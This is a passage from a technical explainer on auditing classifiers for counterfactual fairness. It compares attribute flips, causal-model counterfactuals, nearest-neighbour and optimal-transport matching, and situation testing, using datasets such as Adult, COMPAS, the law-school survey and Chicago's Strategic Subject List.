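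From this point of view, the forest in Hooker and Mentch's simulation does rely on x2, because its output changes when x2 changes and x1 stays fixed. The flip test correctly detects this reliance, but it doesn't show that x2 affects the outcome, or that many predictions for real rows would be different without x2.

A model's output on an unrealistic row matters most when somebody claims that the model does not use an attribute at all. If changing only that attribute changes the output, the claim is false, however strange the row, provided that the software accepts the row and its outputs do not vary by chance. This may be all an auditor needs if a law or contract forbids using the column. Outputs on such rows also matter to a developer looking for a programming error, and to anyone who expects the inputs to change. For example, a clerk may enter the wrong sex, or a lender may start to serve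 couples that its old forms did not allow for. The census records in Adult date from 1994, when no American state allowed two women to marry, so a combination missing from them may appear in a lender's applications today.

A model's behaviour on real cases matters more for questions about how many people it affects or which of two models a lender should choose. Another of Zhu and Apley's simulations shows how off-distribution rows can distort a comparison. They trained a neural network, a gradient boosting model and a random forest on 10,000 rows, and all three explained about 97% of the variation in the outcome. Columns 2 and 3 had a correlation of 0.9, but the simulated outcome depended more on column 2. Permutation importance ranked the two columns correctly in the network (2.32 against 1.58) but reversed them in the forest (1.87 against 2.01). Accumulated local effects ranked them correctly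 in all three models. The forest's predictions were much less accurate than the network's on test rows without the usual correlations, which probably explains the reversal.

If a test changes an applicant's sex but leaves the relationship field as "husband", it creates a female husband. A lender comparing the flip rates of two models that differ mainly on such rows could wrongly conclude that one relies more on sex when deciding real applications. A model could respond differently to rows unlike real ones, so its behaviour on them does not settle how it treats real cases.

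### Checks an auditor can run

The simplest check before flipping sex is to tabulate it against every other column and look for empty or nearly empty cells. Yu and colleagues' tool does this with histograms, which show no women among the husbands. Counting complete rows would not work, because most possible combinations of all the columns in the Adult dataset never occur.

Dahal and Kacker summarize each such table by its mutual information, which measures how much knowing one column reduces uncertainty about the other and is zero when the columns are independent. They treat a plain flip as safe if the attribute's mutual information with every other column is at most 0.1. In Adult, sex exceeds this limit with relationship (0.27) and marital status (0.12). In COMPAS, no pair of columns exceeds 0.05.

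Mutual information is an average over all rows, so it can be low even when flipping an attribute creates contradictions in a few of them. Suppose half the people in a table are women and 1% of all the people are pregnant. Flipping sex turns every pregnant woman into a pregnant man, yet the mutual information between sex and pregnancy is only about 0.007, far below the threshold.

Checking each altered row separately avoids this weakness. Dahal and Kacker derive constraints from the data with FP-Growth, an algorithm that finds values that often occur together, and count an altered row as natural only if it satisfies those constraints. The two checks can give different results. On German Credit, sex passes the mutual information check, but only 45% of the plain flips satisfy the constraints. The dataset has only 1,000 records, so some of the constraints may be accidents of the sample.

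A density filter asks how common rows like the altered one are. Measuring the distance to the nearest real record is a poor way to do this, since an attribute flip always produces a row that is one column away from its own base row. A better way uses the fact that the other columns, x, come from a real person. How common the altered row is relative to the base row then depends only on the attribute:

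p(x, a′) / p(x, a) = p(a′ given x) / p(a given x)

An auditor can estimate the right-hand side by training a separate classifier to predict sex from the other columns. For a man whose relationship is "not in family", this classifier might give a 40% probability of being female. The ratio is then 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so the altered row is about two-thirds as likely as the original. For a husband, the ratio is close to zero. The auditor still has to choose a cut-off for the ratio and should check whether a different one would change the conclusion.

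Filtered rows should stay in the report, under a separate heading. Suppose an auditor flips sex for 1,000 men and obtains these invented results:

| Base rows | Number | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual row plausible | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Counterfactual row off-distribution (husbands) | 600 | 72 | 12% |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

The overall rate of 8% comes mostly from husbands whose sex was changed to female. The 2% is more reliable, because the training data include both unmarried men and unmarried women, but it describes only unmarried men. Applying it to husbands would assume that the model uses sex in the same way for both groups, which we cannot confirm from the data. Dropping the 600 husbands would therefore exclude most of the men from the audit without showing that the model treats them fairly.

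Two more checks can help interpret the 12%. The auditor can also change "husband" to "wife" in those 600 rows and report the new rate next to the old one. If 72 flips fall to 10, most of them probably depended on the impossible combination, although offsetting weights on the two columns could produce the same fall. An auditor with access to the training procedure can also retrain the model several times. If the retrained models agree about the 400 plausible rows but disagree about which husbands flip, this suggests that the models are extrapolating. Agreement is weaker evidence against extrapolation, since forests trained in the same way can all make the same error where there is no training data.

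Any filter that relies on past data will also mark some real people as implausible, such as women in occupations that few women have entered. The model may treat these applicants worst because its training data includes so few people like them. An auditor should check some of the excluded rows by hand before concluding that no such person will apply.

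## Building counterfactuals from a causal model

A written rule can change "husband" to "wife" when a tester flips sex, but it can't determine how many hours the same person would have worked or what they would have earned. Filling in those columns requires a theory of how the attribute affects them. A structural causal model expresses such a theory as equations, so a tester can change the attribute and compute the effects on the other columns. The resulting flip rate estimates how many decisions would have been different if people had belonged to the other group, rather than how much the classifier relies on the attribute's column.

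### Three steps for one applicant

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner et al., 2017) describes a causal model as a triple (U, V, F). V contains the observed variables, which are the columns of the table. U contains unobserved background factors that none of the columns cause. F contains an equation for each column, which calculates its value from its causes and the background factors. Drawing an arrow from each cause to each of its effects gives the causal graph.

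Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least 42 (in thousands) and does not use the applicant's group, A. The assumed model has one equation:

income = 45 − 8A + U

Membership of the group A = 1 lowers a person's income by 8, and U stands for everything else that affects it. The lender rejects an applicant with A = 1 and an income of 39. The counterfactual row takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues call abduction, action and prediction:

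1. Infer the unobserved factors from the record. Since 39 = 45 − 8 + U, this applicant has U = 2.
2. Set the attribute to its new value, A = 0.
3. Recompute the columns it affects, keeping U the same. Income becomes 45 + 2 = 47.

The lender would approve the loan at an income of 47. Flipping only A does not change the decision, because A is not an input and the income stays at 39.

To get a flip rate, the tester repeats this for every base row. If U is spread evenly between −10 and 10 in both groups, incomes in group A = 1 run from 27 to 47. The 40% of that group who earn between 34 and 42 would gain approval, and the 40% of group A = 0 who earn between 42 and 50 would lose it, so the flip rate is 40%.

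Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every record (x, a), every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y given X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y given X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) is the prediction after setting A to a′ and recomputing the columns it affects. Both sides condition on the person's actual record because it provides the information about U. The definition requires that the person would have had the same chance of each prediction if they had belonged to the other group. It uses probabilities because a record often narrows U down without determining it exactly, so more than one counterfactual row is possible. In the toy case the record determines U exactly, so counterfactual fairness means a flip rate of zero.

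A predictor is always counterfactually fair if it uses only quantities that the attribute does not affect, such as U. The toy lender could do this by approving applicants whose income + 8A is at least 42. The rejected applicant would then be approved with a total of 39 + 8 = 47, and so would the causal counterfactual, whose total is also 47. But an attribute flip lowers the total to 39 and reverses the decision. A lender with an income threshold therefore cannot pass both tests, so an auditor has to decide which one matters before running either.

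Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who have no more accidents than anyone else. Pricing by colour alone overcharges members of that race. A linear model that also receives race can subtract the effect of race on colour and base the price on aggressiveness.

### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's average grade in the first year from race, sex, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the entrance exam (LSAT). They believed that race and sex affect all three academic measures, so a fair predictor could not use GPA or LSAT directly. They compared four predictors by root mean squared error, a measure of how far predictions typically miss:

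| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Race, sex, GPA, LSAT | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K | An estimate of "knowledge", a hidden factor assumed to be independent of race and sex | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | The parts of GPA and LSAT that race and sex do not predict | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors are 5% to 6% larger than the full model's. Some increase is expected, because the errors are measured against grades that Kusner and colleagues consider biased.

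To test the first two predictors, they treated the model containing "knowledge" as true. They used it to generate data, first with the students' actual race and sex and then with altered values, and compared the distributions of predicted grades. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, to a lesser extent, those of the unaware model, whose GPA and LSAT inputs still depended on race. Changing sex made little difference to either model's predictions, since the fitted equations gave sex almost no effect on GPA and LSAT scores.

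This experiment demonstrates the method, but it is weak evidence that Fair K treats real students fairly, because the same assumptions define both the predictor and the test. Kusner and colleagues anticipate this criticism and reply that researchers normally assess causal methods on simulations in which the assumptions hold. That is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but it does not establish that "knowledge" is independent of race.

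Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* presents software that automates the three steps for a user-supplied graph, and reports the opposite ranking on law-school data. Changing Black students' race to white changed the predicted grade by only 0.001 in a random forest that used race as an input, but by 0.50 in one that did not. Mahajan takes the first figure to mean that the model is fair to individuals despite a large gap between groups. Yet the same analysis estimates that race has a direct effect of 0.55 on that model's predictions and an indirect effect of 0.43. The assumed graph has no common causes of race and grades, so the average change for individuals should be close to the sum of those effects, 0.98. The 0.001 result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

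### Letting some effects through

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of the attribute as unfair. A case from the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that this can be too strict. The university rejected female applicants more often than male ones, partly because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) consider the effect of gender on admission through choice of department fair. They propose changing the attribute only along the paths in the graph judged unfair.

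In the toy case, suppose the effect of 8 has two parts, one through weekly hours and one through lower pay for the same hours:

hours = 40 − 6A + U₁

income = 5 + hours − 2A + U₂

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the original equation, with U = U₁ + U₂. If the lender's regulator accepts the effect through hours, the tester keeps the recorded hours and removes only the pay effect. The rejected applicant's income rises from 39 to 41, and the rejection stands. If both paths are unfair, the income rises to 47 and the decision flips.

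Chiappa and Gillam also use this calculation to make predictions. They infer each person's unobserved factors, remove the attribute's influence along the unfair links and recompute the affected columns. If the path through hours is unfair, the correction adds six hours to this applicant's recorded total. An earlier method by Nabi and Shpitser averages over those columns instead, so it ignores this applicant's recorded hours.

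*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) formally defines path-specific fairness, which becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness if every path counts as unfair. The definition doesn't determine which paths are unfair. Kusner and colleagues would accept the Berkeley admissions result if applicants chose their courses freely. Someone who believes that schools steer girls away from certain subjects could call the same path from gender through course choice to admission unfair, and the admissions records would fit both views.

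According to *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), the classification of paths depends on ethical standards and on what the variables mean in their setting. The people accountable for the decisions, such as legislators, regulators or the institution itself, should therefore make this classification. They should do so before the tester calculates any flip rates, because an analyst who could choose the paths afterwards could often select ones that give a preferred result.

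### Same data, different flip rates

The toy equation assumed that group membership lowers income by 8. The data show only that incomes in the group A = 1 are 8 lower on average. A person's region of birth might affect both their group and their income, while the group itself has no effect. The equation would then be

income = 45 + W

where W has the same spread as U but averages 0 in the group A = 0 and −8 in the group A = 1. This model fits any table of groups and incomes exactly as well as the original. The rejected applicant now has W = −6. Setting A to 0 does not change where the applicant was born, so the income stays at 39 and the decision does not flip.

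The equations can matter even when everyone agrees on the graph. Suppose that group membership does affect income, but that the unobserved factors work in opposite directions in the two groups:

income = 45 + U if A = 0, and 37 − U if A = 1

Since U is spread evenly around zero, each group's incomes have the same distribution as before. The flip rates for these models, and for one in which region and group each account for half of the difference, are as follows:

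| Assumed source of the difference of 8 | Rejected applicant's counterfactual income | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership | 47 | 40% |
| Half group membership, half region of birth | 43 | 20% |
| Region of birth | 39 | 0% |
| Group membership, with unobserved factors working in opposite directions | 43 | 90% |

Even an imaginary experiment that randomly assigned people to groups could not distinguish the 40% from the 90%, because it would measure the average effect on approvals. That effect is the net flip rate, which is 40% in both cases. The last model is implausible as a theory of wages, but the reason for rejecting it comes from outside the data. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are generally "unfalsifiable" for this reason, and describe the untestable parts of a model as conjectures. They also reject the view that race and sex cannot be causes, a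 view that would rule out the calculation entirely.

Real tables have many more possible graphs, about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten columns. Causal discovery algorithms search for graphs that match the statistical relationships in the data, but several graphs often match equally well. For instance, A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are unrelated once B is known. Changing A affects B and C in the first graph but neither in the other two.

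Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, measured how much the choice of causal graph can matter. They repeatedly resampled the training data, ran a discovery algorithm, fitted linear equations to every graph consistent with its output and calculated switch rates under each one. Their positive switch rate is the share of negative predictions that become positive, so its denominator is smaller than a flip rate's.

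In one simulation, a logistic regression used two columns, X1 and X2, but not the sensitive attribute A. The classifier and data stayed the same while the assumptions about the causal graph varied. With no assumptions, changing A from 0 to 1 gave an average switch rate of 20.5% (95% interval: 0% to 60%). Assuming that A comes before the other columns in the causal order raised the average to 57.9% and narrowed the interval to between 50% and 66.7%. Ruling out an arrow from A to X1 instead gave an average of 0.4%.

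Valério and colleagues trained three classifiers on COMPAS without the race column and assumed that no other column could cause race, age or sex. Changing white defendants' race to African-American turned 26.5% to 42.2% of "will not reoffend" predictions into "will reoffend", depending on the classifier. An attribute flip would have changed no predictions, because the classifiers did not use the race column. The intervals were less than five percentage points wide, but they cover only the graphs that the assumptions allow. The method also assumes no hidden common causes.

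Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, allow for hidden common causes in their analysis of the commercial COMPAS scores and reach a very different result on the same dataset. Their graph, built from a discovery algorithm and background knowledge, has no path by which race affects the score, so the counterfactual effect of race is zero regardless of the data. The share of defendants with high scores differs by about 25 percentage points between African-American defendants and others, and under this graph the whole gap comes from common causes. Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race, but they also regard the gap as evidence of racial bias.

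The contrast between the two audits comes partly from the different models they cover, but probably more from their different graphs. In Rho and colleagues' COMPAS graph, race does not affect a defendant's number of prior convictions. Yet the diagram that introduces their method includes such an effect, on the grounds that judges may treat the same conduct more strictly when the defendant belongs to a particular race. Adding that arrow to the COMPAS graph would remove the guarantee of a zero effect.

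The size of an effect may be uncertain even when the causal graph is known. Rho and colleagues therefore calculate the range of values compatible with the data and the graph. For the effect of sex through criminal history and the current charge, the range is −6 to +17 percentage points, so the effect could go in either direction. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting a single flip rate that depends on an arbitrary choice of equations.

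An auditor can also ask how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to change a conclusion. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues did this with law-school data in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019). They built a predictor that was fair if the unobserved factors behind GPA and LSAT were independent, then assumed those factors were correlated. The further the assumed correlation was from zero, the more the predictor's output differed between students and their counterfactual versions.

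Ordinary predictors still had higher unfairness scores at every level of correlation. But Kilbertus and colleagues scored those predictors by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by how much their predictions changed for counterfactual students, so the comparison favours the fair predictor.

*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) describes two newer ways to handle an uncertain graph. One weights each candidate graph by how well it fits the data, and the other groups columns into clusters and learns a coarser graph between them. Weighting can reduce the influence of graphs that fit poorly, but it cannot distinguish graphs that fit equally well. For those, an auditor should report a separate flip rate for each graph that experts consider credible.

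### FairPFN

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained FairPFN, a tabular foundation model, to exclude the causal effects of a chosen attribute from its predictions without requiring the user to supply a causal graph. They trained it on about 1.5 million artificial causal models, for which the correct answers are known.

For each artificial model, the training program generated a table with a binary sensitive attribute, other columns and an outcome. It then cut every arrow leading out of the attribute and regenerated the outcomes. The network learned to predict these new outcomes from the original, biased table. To use the trained network on a new table, a lender also has to mark the sensitive column in the labelled rows. In effect, the network averages over the causal models that could plausibly have produced that table.

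Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on another 600 artificial datasets with known causal effects. In 40% of them, no competing method was both fairer and more accurate, even though some competitors had access to the true causal quantities. The sensitive attribute's average effect on FairPFN's predictions was usually close to zero but sometimes reached 0.2 in either direction, mostly in datasets with fewer than 250 rows.

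The average effect of race was below 0.01 on the real law-school and Adult data. Robertson and colleagues also compared each person's prediction with the prediction for that person's counterfactual row. The largest difference was under 0.05 for the law students. For Adult, it was 0.2 according to the text but 0.75 according to a figure caption. The discrepancy matters because a change of 0.75 would flip any prediction at a cut-off of 0.50.

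To create the counterfactual rows for these two datasets, Robertson and colleagues had to assume a graph and fit equations to it. So although FairPFN itself works without a graph, the evidence that it works on real data depends on an assumed one.

In every artificial causal model used to generate FairPFN's training data, the sensitive attribute is binary and has no causes. Robertson and colleagues report that FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier when the attribute does have causes or when a table has several sensitive attributes. It also cannot yet preserve the attribute's influence along a permitted causal path.

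The toy lender's table could arise because group membership lowers income or because region of birth affects both group membership and income. FairPFN would receive the same inputs and make the same predictions in both cases, even though their outcomes would differ if the effect of group membership were removed.

Pre-training on data from causal models does not remove unfairness by itself. TabPFN was trained on such data, but it learned to predict the ordinary outcomes. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* found that TabPFN's improvements in fairness were moderate and inconsistent.

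Kenfack and colleagues tested the public version of FairPFN on 120 tasks built from US census data. Among the finished models they compared, it had the smallest average group gap, at 4.3 percentage points, but also the lowest AUC, at 0.695. They note that FairPFN aims to remove causal effects, so tests of group gaps and accuracy on real labels do not show that it fails at that aim. An attribute flip would also be a poor test of that aim, because FairPFN receives the sensitive column as an input and may need it to cancel the attribute's effects on other columns, as the lender did by adding 8A to income.

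## Building counterfactuals by matching people or generating rows

A tester who cannot defend a causal graph can instead compare each woman with a similar man in the data, or train a model on the table to generate a plausible male counterpart. Both methods usually avoid rows like the female husband, because each counterpart is either a real record or an imitation of one. But the tester has to define similarity, and the flip rate can depend on that definition as much as it depends on the graph in a causal model.

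### Amazon's fliptest

Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a tool in Amazon's cloud service for checking models for bias, includes a metric named after the flip test. AWS's *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)* gives the formula:

FT = (F⁺ − F⁻) / n_d

Here n_d is the number of people in the disfavoured group. Each person's neighbours are the k members of the favoured group whose records are closest to their own. F⁺ is the number of people in the disfavoured group who have an unfavourable prediction but whose neighbours have a favourable one. F⁻ is the number who have a favourable prediction but whose neighbours have an unfavourable one.

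In this test, Clarify compares predictions for real rows without altering any attribute, so the metric can differ from zero even if the model has no sensitive column as input. The metric is a net figure between −1 and +1. Differences in opposite directions cancel, so a tester should report F⁺ and F⁻ separately.

With one neighbour per person, the metric equals the approval rate among the matched men minus the approval rate among the women. It is a group gap that uses the women's closest male counterparts instead of all men. This improves on the ordinary group gap only if the counterparts are close, and the formula doesn't measure how close they are.

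Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features and advises users to compute the bias metrics themselves. The document describes the metrics for trained models as simple functions of each group's confusion matrix, the table of correct and incorrect predictions. The fliptest is an exception because it also depends on which people count as neighbours. Anyone who rebuilds it has to choose a distance measure, a value of k and a rule for neighbours with different predictions, and different choices can give different results for the same model.

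### Neighbours who are not alike

Loose matches can obscure the effect a tester wants to measure. In Joshi's recidivism study, flipping race in the rows of 10,949 white people changed 28 of the logistic regression's predictions, or 0.3%. Joshi also paired each white person with the nearest Black person by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each column varies and how the columns correlate. The two predictions differed in 4,570 pairs, or 42%.

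Some increase is legitimate. A Black neighbour can have a different age or number of prior arrests, and the model may respond to those differences. But 42% is too high for people who are supposed to be alike. In the same table, the more common prediction makes up 74% of one side of the pairs and 72% of the other. If the pairs were random, the share with different predictions would be

0.74 × 0.28 + 0.26 × 0.72 ≈ 0.39

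The matched pairs therefore disagreed slightly more often than random pairs would have, so the similarity measured by the distance had no bearing on the predictions.

Joshi concludes from these pairs that all four models are biased against Black people, but the people in each pair are matched too loosely to separate the effect of race from that of their other differences.

An auditor can detect useless matches by comparing their disagreement rate with the rate expected from random pairs, as above. Matching people within the same group gives a second benchmark. If the model's predictions also differ in 40% of pairs when white people are matched to the most similar other white people, a rate of 42% across races is little evidence that the model relies on race. The auditor can also set a maximum distance and drop anyone who has no match within it. This makes the remaining pairs more credible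 but excludes the people least like anyone in the other group, whom the model may treat worst.

### Matching whole groups with FlipTest

Nearest-neighbour matching can pair many women with the same man and leave other men unmatched. Optimal transport pairs each woman with a different man and chooses the pairs that minimise the average distance. A woman may not be paired with her nearest neighbour if he is a much better match for someone else.

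The FlipTest method of Black and colleagues applies this idea to fairness testing. To measure the distance between two people, they add up the absolute differences across all columns and square the total. They found that the exact solution was slow to compute for large groups and unstable, since a person's counterpart could change drastically when they drew a new sample of other people. It also provides no counterpart for anyone outside the sample. They therefore approximate it with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The first network, the generator, turns a woman's row into a man's. The second tries to tell the generated men from real ones. The generator's training loss has two parts:

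loss = (how easily the second network spots the generated rows) + λ × (average distance moved)

The first part pushes the generated rows towards the real distribution of men, and the second keeps each generated row close to the woman it came from. The number λ sets the balance between the two parts. In this version, the counterparts are artificial rows, not real people.

The tester then runs the classifier on each woman and her male counterpart. Black and colleagues call the women who get a different label from their counterparts the "flipset" and divide it in two. For a hiring model, the positive flipset contains women labeled "hire" whose counterparts are labeled "reject", and the negative flipset contains women labeled "reject" whose counterparts are labeled "hire".

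They prove that, when the groups are the same size and the matching is exact, the two flipsets are equally large if and only if the model selects both groups at the same rate. Suppose the model hires W women and M men, including both people in B of the matched pairs. The positive flipset then has W − B members and the negative flipset has M − B, so their sizes differ by W − M, whatever B is.

This argument depends only on each person belonging to exactly one pair, so random pairs or even the worst possible matches would give the same difference. The net figure from a one-to-one matching is the group gap, which a tester can calculate without matching anyone. The quality of the matching affects only B and the size and membership of the flipsets.

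Those details can be informative when the group gap is small. Black and colleagues tested a hiring model trained with a published method for equalising hiring rates, on Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova's synthetic data about hair length and work experience. The model hired 30% of 10,000 women and 27% of 10,000 men. Yet 1,215 women were in the positive flipset and 715 in the negative one, so nearly one woman in five had a male counterpart with a different result.

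To find out why, they calculated how members of each flipset differed from their counterparts on average. The women in the positive flipset had much longer hair than their counterparts, by 1.6 standard deviations, and slightly less experience. Those in the negative flipset had 1.3 standard deviations less experience than their counterparts. This suggests that the model rewarded long hair to offset the women's shorter experience, which helped long-haired women but hurt short-haired ones. The model's weights support this interpretation, since hair length had a slightly larger weight than experience (1.4 against 1.2).

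The theorem can also be used to check the approximation. These flipsets differ by 500 women, or 5 percentage points, but the hiring rates differ by only about 3 points. When Black and colleagues trained a second generator to turn men into women, it produced 1,075 and 774 pairs of the same two kinds, a difference of 3 points. The first generator's men were therefore not distributed quite like real men.

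### The Chicago policing test

The best-known FlipTest result concerns Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a set of arrest records that the city compiled to identify people likely to be involved in a violent crime, as a perpetrator or a victim. Black and colleagues deliberately built a biased classifier on these data. It labels a person high-risk if

−53 × age + 25 × narcotics arrests > 65

with both columns rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Race is not an input, so an attribute flip would change no predictions. But narcotics arrests have a weak correlation with race (0.12), and they are arguably a poorer guide to violence than arrests for violent offences.

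The generator turned the rows of 41,560 Black subjects into rows typical of white subjects. Of the 3,683 whom the classifier had labelled high-risk, 1,290 (35%) had a low-risk counterpart. Of the 37,877 labelled low-risk, only 4 had a high-risk counterpart. The 1,290 people in the larger flipset were younger than Black subjects in general and had more narcotics arrests. They also differed most, and most consistently, from their counterparts in narcotics arrests.

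Black and colleagues estimated how many flips the method produces by accident. They drew 10,000 rows for each of two artificial groups that were identical in every column the classifier could use. They then trained a very irregular classifier on random labels, so that even a small error by the generator could change a prediction. A perfect mapping would have produced almost no flips. The generator produced 167 in one direction and 148 in the other, or about 3% of the rows.

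About 3% of all the Black subjects in Chicago flip too, so the total flip rate doesn't separate the biased classifier from the noise check. The direction of the flips does, because the biased classifier has 1,290 flips one way and 4 the other, while the noise check has 167 and 148. The Chicago flips are also concentrated among the high-risk subjects, and a simple linear classifier should produce fewer accidental flips than the irregular one.

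That imbalance is persuasive evidence that the classifier treats the groups differently. By the theorem, though, it is an estimate of the group gap, which the tester could have measured directly from the classifier's predictions. The mapping adds a list of the affected people and the column that sets them apart, but it is a less reliable way to measure the gap. A second generator, which turned white subjects into Black ones, moved 815 from low-risk to high-risk and 3 the other way, implying a gap of about 5 percentage points, compared with 3 for the first generator.

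Matching can also go wrong when the groups differ greatly. In a further test, Black and colleagues matched only people whom the original Chicago scores placed in the high-risk class. The 629 white subjects in that class were all quite young, while the 5,335 Black subjects varied more in age. Since the generated rows had to resemble the white subjects as a group, some older Black subjects received much younger counterparts. The classifier rated 102 Black subjects low-risk but their younger white counterparts high-risk. These flips reflect the classifier's use of age, so they would be poor evidence that it favours Black people.

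### Infinitely many matchings

FlipTest runs without causal assumptions, but determining what would have happened to a particular person still requires them. The toy lender from the causal calculation approves anyone who earns at least 42 (in thousands). Incomes are spread evenly from 27 to 47 in the group A = 1 and from 35 to 55 in the group A = 0. Optimal transport matches people in the two groups by income rank, which in effect adds 8 to every income in the group A = 1. The applicant who earns 39 is matched with someone who earns 47, and the flip rate is 40%.

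The 40% flip rate is correct under a causal model in which group membership accounts for the whole difference in income. If the difference came from region of birth instead, the correct flip rate would be zero, but optimal transport would still give 40% because the incomes would look the same.

In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) prove that optimal transport with squared distances produces the same counterparts as some causal models, including the common linear ones in which each cause adds a fixed amount. They recommend optimal transport as a substitute when the causal model is unknown. They object to the plain flip because it can turn a typical man into an atypical woman, for instance one who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg. That is a good reason to want realistic counterparts, but a realistic counterpart may still differ from the person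 the applicant would have been had the attribute been different.

Even realism leaves the choice open. De Lara and Ganassali (2025), in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, point out that infinitely many mappings turn one continuous distribution exactly into another, so the data cannot single out the right one. They compare three standard choices:

- Optimal transport with squared distances keeps the total movement as small as possible.
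- A quantile-preserving map gives each person a counterpart with the same rank, using a definition of rank that covers several columns at once.
- A triangular map matches the first column by rank, then the second among people with the same value in the first, and so on, so the result depends on the order of the columns.

All three give the same pairs with one column, such as income, but they generally differ with two or more, because there is no single natural way to rank people on income and education together. A tester could therefore get a different flip rate from each, even if all three sets of counterparts are perfectly realistic. De Lara and Ganassali connect each choice to causal models that would justify it, and argue against treating optimal transport as the default.

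Categorical columns such as occupation are also difficult, because there is no obvious distance between a nurse and an electrician. *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals* (2025) extends the method to such columns by treating them as proportions that add up to one. It also describes sequential transport, which maps the columns one at a time, following the order in a causal graph. This removes the ambiguity about order, but the tester again needs a graph.

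Matching by rank also requires deciding which differences between groups to excuse. Black and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts risk from the number of prior arrests alone, in a population where one group has more arrests. Optimal transport mostly pairs members of that group who have two to four arrests with members of the other group who have one. Of 10,000 people in the group with more arrests, 2,572 had a high-risk prediction and a low-risk counterpart, and none had the reverse. With FairTest, an earlier tool that compares people with similar numbers of arrests, the association between group and prediction was smaller in every subgroup examined than in the whole population.

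Black and colleagues suggest choosing between the tools according to the column. If arrests are a strong indicator of risk, it makes sense to compare people with the same number of arrests. If arrests mostly reflect where the police patrol, comparing people with the same rank within their own group may be fairer. The tester therefore decides whether to excuse the difference in arrests before the classifier makes any predictions.

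Black and colleagues also compared FlipTest with the causal model of Kusner and colleagues on the law-school data, using a classifier that took race as an input and predicted whether a student would finish in the top half of the class. The causal model moved 811 of about 1,000 Black applicants from the bottom half to the top, and FlipTest moved 835. They describe the results as nearly identical. But the classifier had put every Black applicant in the bottom half, so both methods could only produce flips from the bottom half to the top. The mapping from white to Black applicants flipped 8,943 of 14,649 people, or 61%, whereas the mapping from Black to white applicants flipped about 83%. Exact mappings would have given the same percentage in both directions. The agreement between 811 and 835 is therefore weak evidence that either figure is right.

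### Comparison groups around a causal counterfactual

Counterfactual situation testing compares two groups of real people, but uses a causal model to choose one of them. It builds on situation testing, a legal method for assessing discrimination complaints. If a woman complains about a lender, the computerised version of situation testing compares the k women most like her (the control group) with the k men most like her (the test group). If the lender refused a larger share of the women than of the men, the difference supports her complaint.

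*Counterfactual Situation Testing* objects that men with the same salary may not be comparable if being a woman has lowered hers. The method therefore uses the three-step causal calculation to work out what her record would have been if she had been a man, and picks the k men closest to that record. The control group stays the same. The evidence is the difference

Δp = share of the control group refused − share of the test group refused

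In the paper's example, a bank approves applicants whose annual salary plus five times their account balance exceeds 225,000. It refuses a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048, which total 70,240 under this rule. The causal model's assumed equations give her male counterfactual a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852, so her test group consists of men with much better finances than hers. Her counterfactual's total is 120,056, so the bank would refuse him too.

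The paper applies this rule to 5,000 simulated applicants, including 1,712 women, whose salaries and balances the simulation had lowered. The table gives the number of women for whom each method found a difference against them:

| Method | k = 15 | k = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation testing | 55 | 204 |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 | 534 |
| Each woman and her own counterfactual only | 376 | 376 |
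| Counterfactual situation testing, with that pair included in the groups | 420 | 557 |

The bank's rule ignores gender, so a man and a woman with identical finances always get the same decision. All 55 cases from ordinary situation testing must therefore come from neighbours whose finances differ, which makes them suspect. A larger k brings in more distant neighbours, which helps explain why the count rises to 204. If k were large enough for each group to contain everyone of that sex, Δp would equal the overall gap between men and women.

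The causal version gives larger counts because it uses the equations that lowered women's salaries in the simulation. Those equations are correct for simulated data, so the 288 cases show that the bank's rule passes on an earlier disadvantage. With real applicants, the result would depend on how well the assumed equations describe the world. The paper concedes that testing for discrimination in a setting already assumed to be biased can sound like "a self-fulfilling prophecy". It responds that the method only produces initial evidence, and that the bank can still argue that it needs to consider income.

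Including the woman and her own counterfactual in the groups adds 44 cases to the 376 that the pair alone would identify. The paper presents these 44 as discrimination that a test of counterfactual fairness misses. In each of them, the bank approved everyone in the test group, including the counterfactual. It must also have approved the woman herself, because a refusal would have put her among the 376. None of these 44 women lost a loan, though the differences in their neighbourhoods may point to other women whom the bank refused.

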